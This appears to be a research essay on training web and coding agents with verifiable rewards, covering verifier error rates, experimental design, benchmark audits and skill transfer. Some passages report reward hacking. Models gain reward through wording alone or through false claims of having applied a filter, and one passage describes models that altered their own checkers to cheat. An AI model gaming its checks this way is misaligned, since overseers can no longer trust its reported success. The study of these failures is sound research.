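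ColorBrowserAgent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, was close behind at 71.2%. A system based on Anthropic's Claude Code scored 68.0%, and OpenAI's own web agent, Operator, scored 58.1%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the top score in late 2026 is probably at least 71.6%.

A capable model may not score well without this kind of support. In the audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved at most 38% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, even after human review. The far smaller Llama model trained in *WebAgent-R1* scored 44.8% by the automatic checks. The audit limited GPT-5.5 to 25 actions or fewer, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

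On live websites, small trained agents have nearly caught up with proprietary ones. The 8B model from Yang and colleagues averaged 69.2% over the three benchmarks in up to 50 steps. Google's computer-use model averaged 69.3% and GPT-5 averaged 65.8%, both in up to 100 steps. An open model with 235 billion parameters and no extra training averaged 62.3%. GPT-5 was still far ahead of the 8B model on WebVoyager, scoring 90.6% to its 74.6%. The proprietary models' scores come from earlier papers, and the websites may have changed since.

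A "prompted" model may already have had reinforcement learning on web tasks, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have used it before release. An outside developer's score can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the prompt.

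## How can the gap be measured?

The measured gap between the web and the simulated worlds depends on the scale used, and we can't identify its cause by choosing a different scale. To find the cause, researchers would have to change only the verifier used in training, then score every trained model with the best verifier available. WebArena has enough tasks to detect a 10-point effect this way, but probably not a 5-point one.

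### Four scales for the same gains

The table recomputes the 7B model's gains using the scores Xi and colleagues measured before training and after ScalingInter-RL. Headroom closed is the gain divided by 100% minus the starting score. The ratio is the final score divided by the starting score. The log-odds gain is the change in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate.

| Environment | Points | Headroom closed | Ratio | Log-odds |
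|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 16.2 | 18% | 2.7 | 1.18 |
| Search | 19.5 | 24% | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| TextCraft | 49.0 | 84% | 2.2 | 2.64 |
| BabyAI | 30.0 | 90% | 1.45 | 2.67 |
| SciWorld | 55.5 | 56% | 38 | 4.47 |

WebArena comes last in points and in headroom closed, but second in the ratio. In log-odds, the search task comes last.

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding whether to train a web agent, because they show how many more tasks it will complete out of every hundred.

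Headroom closed is the share of failures that training removed. It allows BabyAI's gain to be compared with the others despite its high starting score, but it assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. If WebArena's checker rejects a fifth of successes, a perfect agent would score 80%, and the same 16.2-point gain would close 23% of the actual headroom.

The ratio is useful for comparing how many attempts a success takes before and after training. On WebArena, the model needed about ten attempts per success before training and about four afterwards. But the ratio is unreliable when the starting score is tiny. SciWorld's ratio of 38 depends on three initial successes out of 200, and a fourth would have reduced it to 28.5.

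Log-odds suit questions about learning itself. In the idealised model of training with a drift penalty, and without division by the standard deviation, the final log-odds gain is J/β, where J is the verifier's Youden index and β is the strength of the penalty. Halving J therefore halves the log-odds gain from any starting score, while the loss in points depends on that score. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the log-odds of an average score only approximate this relationship.

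The scale also affects how certain the gap is. TextCraft leads WebArena by 33 points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 52. In log-odds, it leads by 1.46, with an interval of about 0 to 2.9. BabyAI's lead in log-odds could easily be due to chance. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

### Estimating the verifier's error rates

These scales measure only improvement. To measure verifiability, researchers need to know how often the verifier misjudges attempts by the model they are training. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, because more computing power won't help if J is zero or negative.

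Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts 200. Reviewers label 100 of the accepted attempts and find that 20 were failures. They also label 100 of the rejected attempts and find that 10 were successes. Scaled up, that makes 40 wrong acceptances and 80 wrong rejections. The model therefore succeeded 160 + 80 = 240 times and failed 760 times, which gives

- false-positive rate: 40/760 = 5%
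- false-negative rate: 80/240 = 33%
- J = 0.61

The verifier rejected a third of the successful attempts, even though only a tenth of its rejections were wrong. That false-negative rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 22% to 47% if we treat the number of correct acceptances as known. Labelling 400 rejections instead of 100, with the same share wrong, would narrow the interval to 27% to 40%. When success is rare, most labelling should go into rejected attempts.

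*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures errors as a share of each verdict, as the reviewers in this example did at first. It calls a verifier "one-sided" when its rejections are nearly always right but a non-negligible share of its acceptances are wrong. These shares change with the model's success rate even if the verifier stays the same, so the two error rates (the share of failures accepted and the share of successes rejected) are better for comparing stages of training.

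Reviewers can also waste effort by labelling many attempts at the same task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors fell independently, and 1 would mean that the verifier was either right about a whole group or wrong about all of it. With k attempts per group and correlation ρ, the effective number of independent attempts is

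k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

At this correlation, labelling all 800 attempts in 100 groups gives only as much information about the error rates as labelling 170 attempts, each at a different task. Reviewers should therefore spread most of their labels across tasks and label a few complete groups to estimate the correlation.

The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots and about zero for answers with units attached. Some of the correlation may come from problem difficulty, since errors that are common on hard problems and rare on easy ones will cluster even if they are independent within each problem. Xin doesn't separate this effect from dependence between errors within a problem.

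Errors affect training differently when they cluster. If every success in a group is rejected, the group is only wasted, but if some are rejected and others accepted, training discourages good attempts.

### Checking again as the model improves

The verifier's error rates on the untrained model's attempts may not hold for long. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematical solutions, detected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17.

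Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often make easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, so the solution looks sound. When verifiers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, it was often because they had produced a wrong answer of their own. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how quickly a verifier becomes less accurate as a single model trains.

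Gupta and Joshi report two cases in which the reward became less reliable during training. In one, the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In the other, a weak judge applied medical grading criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

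Rule-based checks could become more or less accurate. Xin cites one study in which stronger models wrote correct answers in more varied forms, so more of them were wrongly rejected. Another found that training could lead a model to use a single format in over 99% of its answers. That would reduce wrong rejections if the checker accepts the format.

Cai and colleagues smooth their running estimate of the false-negative rate with a moving average, so it follows changes in the model without fluctuating sharply at every step. A version for web navigation would also have to check a sample of acceptances.

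Low error rates at the start of training are not enough either, as Egashira and colleagues showed with one-sided near misses. Reviewers should look for features that the wrongly accepted attempts share, such as a claim to have applied a filter, and count how often those features appear as training continues.

### An experiment that changes only the verifier

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a good model for the main experiment, because its two sets of runs differed only in the tests that set the reward. A web version could use self-hosted sites whose databases the researchers can read, with five verifiers:

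- the best available check, which reads the site's stored data and which people have audited
- WebArena's original check
- an LLM judge
- the best check with random errors added, to match both error rates of the original check
- the best check with random errors added, to match both error rates of the judge

The difference in gains between training with the best check and with the original would show how much the original's errors reduce gains overall. The difference between the original and its randomised match would show how much of that reduction comes from the pattern of the errors, since both checks have the same error rates at the start of training.

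Every run would use the same starting model, training tasks, number of rollouts, turn limit and amount of compute. The best check would then score all the trained models on held-out tasks. People should also review a sample of those scores, because the model trained on the best check has had the most opportunity to find that check's flaws.

Before training, researchers can score the same stored attempts with each verifier and compare the resulting GRPO advantages. Xin did this with four rule-based checkers, and each pair disagreed about the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Verifiers that agree this closely will train similar models at first, so the experiment needs verifiers that disagree more often.

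The same design can test the rival explanations. Researchers could vary environment noise by making a fixed share of pages fail to load, without changing the verifier. They could vary the starting success rate by giving half of the models a warm start. Crossing these two factors with the type of check (best or original) gives eight combinations.

If verifier error is the main limit on web gains, the better check should raise the uplift substantially even with reliable pages and a warm start. If rare success is the main limit, the warm start should raise it far more than the better check does. The factors may also interact, because wrong acceptances in theory do the most harm when successes are rare. A better check could therefore help most without a warm start.

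The choice of scale alone can create an apparent interaction. Suppose a better check adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success for two models. A model that would otherwise finish at 5% rises to 8%, while one that would otherwise finish at 30% rises to 41%. In percentage points, the better check seems to help the second model almost four times as much.

Researchers should also record how many groups contain both successes and failures, instead of inferring the number from the average score. In Xin's data, one checker accepted 26% of answers, so about 9% of groups would have had identical rewards if every problem had been equally hard. The actual share was 65%. The upper estimates of mixed groups for the five environments could be just as far off.

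Using the same training settings for every starting point can favour one of them. Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 training configurations for web agents and found that the best settings depended on how much warm start the model had received. Concentrating on partly mastered tasks helped when training began from the untrained model but hurt after a warm start. Each starting point therefore needs to be tuned separately, with an equal budget.

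Repeating every configuration would take too much compute, so they resampled the finished runs 1,000 times and counted how often each setting produced the best result. This is a sensible way to choose settings. But for their main comparison they averaged the best two of ten reinforcement learning runs, which estimates how well a good run does. An experiment on verifiers should count every run, since some verifiers may do well only in lucky runs.

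### How many test tasks and training runs?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test tasks. This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models attempt the same tasks, researchers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. The last column assumes that this happens on 20% of tasks:

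| Success rates | Tasks per model, independent results | Tasks, same set for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 | 630 |
| 25% and 35% | 330 | 155 |

If the two models' results on the 50 WebArena tasks that Xi and colleagues used were independent, the second model would have to score about 26 points higher for this chance of detecting the difference.

Even these numbers are too low if the tasks resemble one another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use tools, built 201 tasks from 47 templates. It treated the templates as the independent units and resampled whole templates to calculate its intervals. WebArena has 812 tasks from 241 templates, or 3.4 per template. If the differences between two models correlate at 0.3 within a template, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 2.4 × 0.3 = 1.7. Detecting 10 points would then take about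 265 tasks, and detecting 5 points would take about 1,080, which is more than WebArena has. Researchers should also keep the test templates out of training.

Running each test several times reduces the uncertainty caused by the agent's randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs of the same agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluation, likewise recommends calculating power in advance and treats collecting more responses as a way to increase it.

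Scores probably vary much more when the agent is retrained than when it is retested. If scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a simple comparison needs about 16 runs per verifier to detect a 5-point effect and about 4 to detect a 10-point effect. These estimates are slightly too low when the number of runs is very small.

The crossed experiment uses its runs more efficiently. With six runs in each of the eight combinations, it compares 24 runs using one check with 24 using the other. If training variation is the only source of noise, it can detect an average difference of about 4 points between the checks. The check's effect would have to differ by about 8 points between runs with and without a warm start for the experiment to detect that difference. Extra training runs don't make up for a small test set, because every model attempts the same tasks.

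An average can also hide occasional failures. If a verifier causes one training run in ten to collapse, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will collapse. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### Separating reward from success

The training reward can rise because the model gets better or because the verifier's errors change. Let a be the false-positive rate, b the false-negative rate and s the true success rate, with 0 marking the start of training and 1 the end. Then

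change in reward = J₀ × (s₁ − s₀) + (a₁ − a₀) × (1 − s₁) − (b₁ − b₀) × s₁

The first term is the real improvement, as the original verifier would have measured it. The second comes from rewarding a different share of failures, and the third from rejecting a different share of successes.

Suppose training raises the true success rate from 10% to 20%. Suppose it also raises the verifier's false-positive rate from 4% to 10%, because the model finds a few weak checks, and lowers the false-negative rate from 40% to 20%, because the model learns the expected wording. The average reward then rises from 9.6% to 24.0%. Of those 14.4 points, 5.6 come from real improvement, 4.8 from newly rewarded failures and 4.0 from successes that the verifier would previously have rejected.

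These error rates are invented, but the two scores are close to those Xi and colleagues measured on WebArena, so their scores alone can't rule out a split like this one. Reviewers would have to label attempts from both before and after training to rule it out.

### What researchers should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make studies of faulty rewards comparable. Its main items are:

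- Verifier: its name, version and settings, which answers it can handle, and the separate grader used for evaluation.
- Verifier error: both error rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers should also describe the pattern of errors, test false positives and false negatives separately, try to fool any model used as a verifier, and count invalid responses.
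- Training: a trusted reward alongside the training reward, the final and best versions of the model, success with one attempt and with several, and the variation between runs.
- Evaluation: more than one model family, comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone, benchmarks newer than the model, a test for memorised answers, and results by problem and category.
- Rewards without reference labels: how often the reward itself agrees with gold labels.
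- Data: audited reference answers, demonstrations filtered by true success, and published verdicts and code.

The comparison with a format reward would show how much of a web agent's gain comes from learning to write valid actions.

The protocol comes mostly from research on single answers in mathematics and code, so it leaves out several things that can change the result for an agent that takes many steps. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

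Researchers should report the turn limits in training and testing, the number of rollouts per task and the share of mixed groups. They should also describe the starting prompt and any warm start.

Each reviewed failure needs a label for its cause, so that a page that didn't load isn't counted as a verifier error or an agent error. A study should also report how the sites are reset and whether rollouts can affect one another.

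When a model acts as the judge, the evidence it sees matters as much as its version. A judge that sees only the last three screenshots may have a different error rate on a 30-step task than on a 5-step one, so researchers should report error rates by the length of the attempt. Measuring only at the start and end of training can also miss changes in between. In some environments where the model being trained could alter its own checker, it tried to cheat early on and failed, stopped trying, and later cheated successfully.

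A correct final state doesn't show whether the agent changed anything else on the way. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the stated goal on 87.6% and 88.1% of tasks, but they were 16.4 points apart once the evaluation accounted for side effects. A reward that checks only the goal would score the two models almost equally.

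## Do models trained on verifiable rewards meet the same limit in deployment?

The same limit probably doesn't apply as a general rule in deployment. Code that passes its tests often falls short of what a software project would accept, and small agents carry little skill from one environment to another. But developers can train models on work that has no answer key by using language models as judges. The transfer experiments also don't compare easy-to-check tasks with hard-to-check ones.

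### What the argument needs

The argument about deployment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning raises success less on tasks that are harder to check.
2. Real work is mostly hard to check.
3. Therefore, training on verifiable rewards will help least with real work.

The premises don't lead to the conclusion by themselves. Reinforcement learning needs a checker during training, but a trained model can do a task that nobody checks. A model that learned to fix bugs by passing tests can still try to fix one in a project that has no tests. The argument therefore needs two further claims:

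- The training claim: developers can't train a model directly on hard-to-check tasks, or can do so only badly.
- The transfer claim: skill that a model learns on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to hard-to-check ones.

The conclusion follows only if both claims are true, because developers could avoid the limit either by training directly on hard-to-check tasks or by relying on skill that carries over from easily checked ones.

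Jason Wei's verifier's law is a mild form of the training claim. Wei claims that less verifiable tasks are harder to train on, not that training on them is impossible.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in its *Research Update* (2025) that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on automatic scoring. It says we might therefore expect that "AI systems will perform better on tasks that can be automatically evaluated". If so, benchmark scores would make AI systems look more useful than they are, because people often give them work that no program can score.

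METR offers this as a hypothesis and leaves both further claims open. It asks how well LLM judges could replace verifiable rewards on messier tasks, and it saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on goals that tests don't measure.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning helps much less in environments the agent hasn't trained on, which supports a more general version of the transfer claim. They attribute the smaller gains to differences in background knowledge and in what the agent can see and do, not to how hard the tasks are to check.

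### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software is a good place to examine the second premise because projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In the 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original developer's tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have accepted without changes.

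Four of the 15 attempts passed the existing tests. All four lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's code could still have saved time.

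Both projects have high standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. Fifteen attempts by one model are also too few to give a precise rate.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, by five models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

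The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points below the test scores on average. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have satisfied the maintainers. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

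METR doesn't take this as proof of a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the problems. METR did make the review more lenient in one respect, by asking the maintainers to ignore whether a change came with its own tests.

The gap also grew by 9.6 points a year, which might mean that training improves test results more than real quality. The evidence for this growth is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

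Even a reliable increase in the gap between test scores and acceptance rates wouldn't show that training favours the tests. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% raises acceptance from 20% to 30%. The gap then grows from 20 to 30 points, even though the quality of a typical passing change stays the same.

Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Either the improvement carried over from other training, or Anthropic trained for code quality directly. Either explanation would count against the deployment argument, but METR's data doesn't show which is correct.

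These studies support the premise that a convenient automatic check often misses part of the job, but they don't show that the missing part is impossible to check. Ordinary software tools can detect many formatting and typing errors, so a developer could add those checks to the reward. It is harder to write a rule that checks whether documentation is clear.

### Faulty tests in the standard coding benchmarks

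Tests can also give wrong results on the part of the job they cover. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

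This seems to conflict with METR's finding that the tests had rejected an acceptable change on only 1 of 27 problems. But METR's sample was small enough that its 95% interval reaches about 18%. OpenAI also counted problems whose tests could reject a working solution, even though those tests may accept others.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers, five per task, found 249.

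Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so they reject good work. Others cover too little of the requested feature and accept unfinished work. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this second problem most often, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those must be broken. Some of these passes may be correct guesses about hidden requirements, and others may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted.

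Coding is supposed to be a checkable field, so these audits make the boundary between checkable and uncheckable work less clear. They also show that models can improve quickly on a benchmark with many faulty checks. The first premise could still be true, because the developers may have trained their models with better tests than the benchmark uses.

### Training without an answer key

Developers trained chatbots on learned models of human preferences before *Tulu 3*, so reinforcement learning on language models does not require an automatic check. The training claim must therefore be about the quality and cost of the reward.

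Developers can reward open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks separately. The reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. METR's reviewers looked for problems with core function, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of code quality. A developer could turn those categories into a rubric.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a coding task, and all eight pass the tests. If the tests alone set the reward, every solution gets 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. Now suppose a rubric with the five criteria gives two solutions 4/5 and the other six 2/5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.173, so the advantages are

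(0.8 − 0.5)/0.173 = +1.73 and (0.4 − 0.5)/0.173 = −0.58

These are the same advantages as in a group with two successes and six failures. Training can now favour better documentation and cleaner code, although all eight solutions get the same test results.

Gupta and Joshi describe how developers have extended such rewards to medicine, science and open-ended writing. They warn that a judge can give wrong verdicts and that the rubric's criteria can also be badly chosen. For example, if a criterion requires only that a function have documentation, a model can satisfy it with a useless sentence, and the judge would reward poor work even though its verdict was correct.

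Judges also make more mistakes on difficult material. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

Some of the improvement in a judge's score may also be superficial. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used GRPO to train a model against a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing keeps the argument the same, so that part of the gain must have come from wording. Undeserved credit can also grow during training, as it did when a weak judge applied medical grading criteria.

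Still, the strong claim that training needs a cleanly checkable reward is wrong. Bai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used mostly LLM judges on live websites, where open-ended requests have no stored answer, and gained between 12 and 17 points. But it is easier to judge whether an agent found a suitable product than whether a legal argument is sound, so we can't infer from web tasks how well judges will work on harder material. To find out, people would have to compare the work from before and after training themselves, rather than rely on the judge's own scores.

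### Does skill carry over?

Xi and colleagues ran the transfer experiments with the software from *AgentGym-RL*, which Xi also led. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in one environment at a time, then tested each trained model in all five: WebShop, a search-based question set called SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI. They averaged eight attempts per test task to reduce chance variation.

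They first looked at transfer to harder tasks in the same environment. They split the tasks into easy and hard according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them, then trained on only one half. The table gives the 7B model's average scores on the hard test tasks, in percent:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
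| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64% to 94% of the gain from training on the hard tasks. A developer who can check only the easier tasks in an environment could therefore improve performance on the harder ones, if both require similar skills.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in TextWorld, a text adventure game. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a game with two rooms and three objects raised its success rate in a larger game, with eight rooms and twelve objects, from 3% to 27%. Training it instead with eight rooms but only three objects raised success in the larger game to 51%, the same as training on the larger game directly.

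The transfer was positive but much smaller on real software tasks. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks with small test suites raised its results by 4.8 points on tasks with medium-sized suites and 3.6 points on tasks with large ones.

Transfer to a different environment was much weaker. This table shows how the 7B model's scores changed in the experiments by Xi and colleagues, in percentage points:

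| Trained on | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | 41.5 | 3.4 |

Only about 8% of the average gain carried over to other environments. The 3B model's results were similar, with average gains of 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.3 in the others.

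The results behind these averages vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results. The skill transferred because both environments reward good searching.

Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3% but raised the 3B model's from 15.3% to 28.4%. Xi and colleagues explain the 7B model's drop by noting that BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, so the agent comes to depend on the list and struggles without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same lists and improved.

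Training in several environments works better mainly because it covers more of them. A 7B model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% from training on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score barely changed. A model that Xi and colleagues trained on all five environments in turn did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them.

Training in a second environment added little to the model's gains in environments it had never trained in. Xi and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of environments with the 7B model. The average gain in the three remaining environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. Two environments are too few to predict what frontier developers would gain, since they can train much larger models in many more environments.

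A program can score every environment in both studies, so the weak transfer can't come from moving to tasks that are hard to check. It shows that agents can struggle in an unfamiliar setting even when the rules are clear. An unfamiliar but checkable task could be a worse match for a model's training than a familiar task that nobody can score. These experiments don't test the claim that checkability affects transfer, because they don't vary checkability.

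### Long computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is closer to real office work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up personal details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user.

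The benchmark reports full completion, the share of tasks with every requirement met, and a partial score, the average credit across all tasks. These are the June 2026 results with up to 500 steps and several actions allowed per step:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Agents finished far fewer than half of the tasks, so a partial score of about half overstates how much of this work they can do unaided. On the tasks they didn't finish, they usually missed more than one last detail. Claude Opus 4.8's completed tasks account for 20.6 points of its partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't complete, on which it earned an average of 34.2/79.4 = 43% of the available credit.

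Agents also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Agents often forgot a requirement, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

These failures don't support the deployment argument, because the benchmark's tasks are mostly checkable. Programs determine about 88% of the total score, and an LLM judge determines the rest. The low completion rates therefore can't show what happens on work that nobody can check.

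But the checks took a lot of work. The developers built 31 websites whose data they could control and wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Two people then tried each task from start to finish. The developers also looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work, and for correct solutions that the checks would reject. This much preparation can make realistic work checkable, so for many office tasks the second premise is about how much work the checks take.

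A defender of the argument could reply that high costs leave developers with few such tasks to train on. That would explain the low scores, but so would the tasks' length. Agents also did badly when they had to recover information missing from the instructions, which would be hard however they were trained.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the corrected version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, when each model could take only one action per step, Opus 4.8 fully completed 18.5% of tasks, up from 13.9% for Opus 4.7. Stronger models have appeared since, so the June scores are not an upper limit.

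Later results may not be comparable with earlier ones. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses 82 offline tasks from the August 2026 release instead of all 108. A higher completion rate on this subset could come from a better agent or easier tasks.

### What outsiders can infer from a frontier score

We can't tell from a benchmark score which rewards produced a skill. Suppose a new model gets much better at noticing when it should ask the user about an expense claim. Its developer may have trained it on simulated office tasks whose outcomes a program checks, or used an LLM judge to reward sensible questions. The skill may also have carried over from coding, where asking about unclear requirements is useful. The score fits all three explanations, so we can't distinguish them unless the developer discloses the training rewards.

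Success in deployment shows that any limit in training did not prevent that level of performance, but it doesn't show whether the training claim or the transfer claim was wrong. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked a suitable reward or rarely succeeded during practice, or the task may have been too long for it.

Published benchmarks also become less useful for this purpose over time. OSWorld 2.0 released its tasks and websites, so others could train on them or build close copies. A later rise in the score might then show that direct training works on checkable office tasks but give little evidence about transfer to new ones.

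In experiments with open models, researchers know exactly which rewards they used. But these experiments mostly involve models with a few billion parameters and a handful of environments. We know how well stronger models perform, but their training history is rarely public.

### A discount or a ceiling?

The argument goes wrong mainly in its last step. Results from training with LLM judges have already disproved the strong form of the training claim, and nobody has tested the transfer claim by varying how hard the tasks are to check.

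The first premise is also only partly true, since moderate random errors usually do little harm and WebArena's smaller gains may have other causes. The second premise is stronger, if "hard to check" means that an easy check misses something important.

Training on tests and reference answers will probably help less with the parts of a job that those checks leave out, especially when the job is unlike anything in training. The benefit in real use would then be smaller, but it could still grow.

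For example, suppose training raises a model's test pass rate on coding tasks from 20% to 60%, and maintainers accept half of the passing solutions both before and after training. The share of tasks with acceptable solutions then rises from 10% to 30%. This is a gain of 20 points instead of 40, but the amount of acceptable work still triples.

If there were a ceiling, test scores would keep rising while the share of work that people accept stopped growing. METR's maintainers accepted more of newer models' work, at least up to models released in late 2025, so the evidence in software so far fits a discount better than a ceiling.
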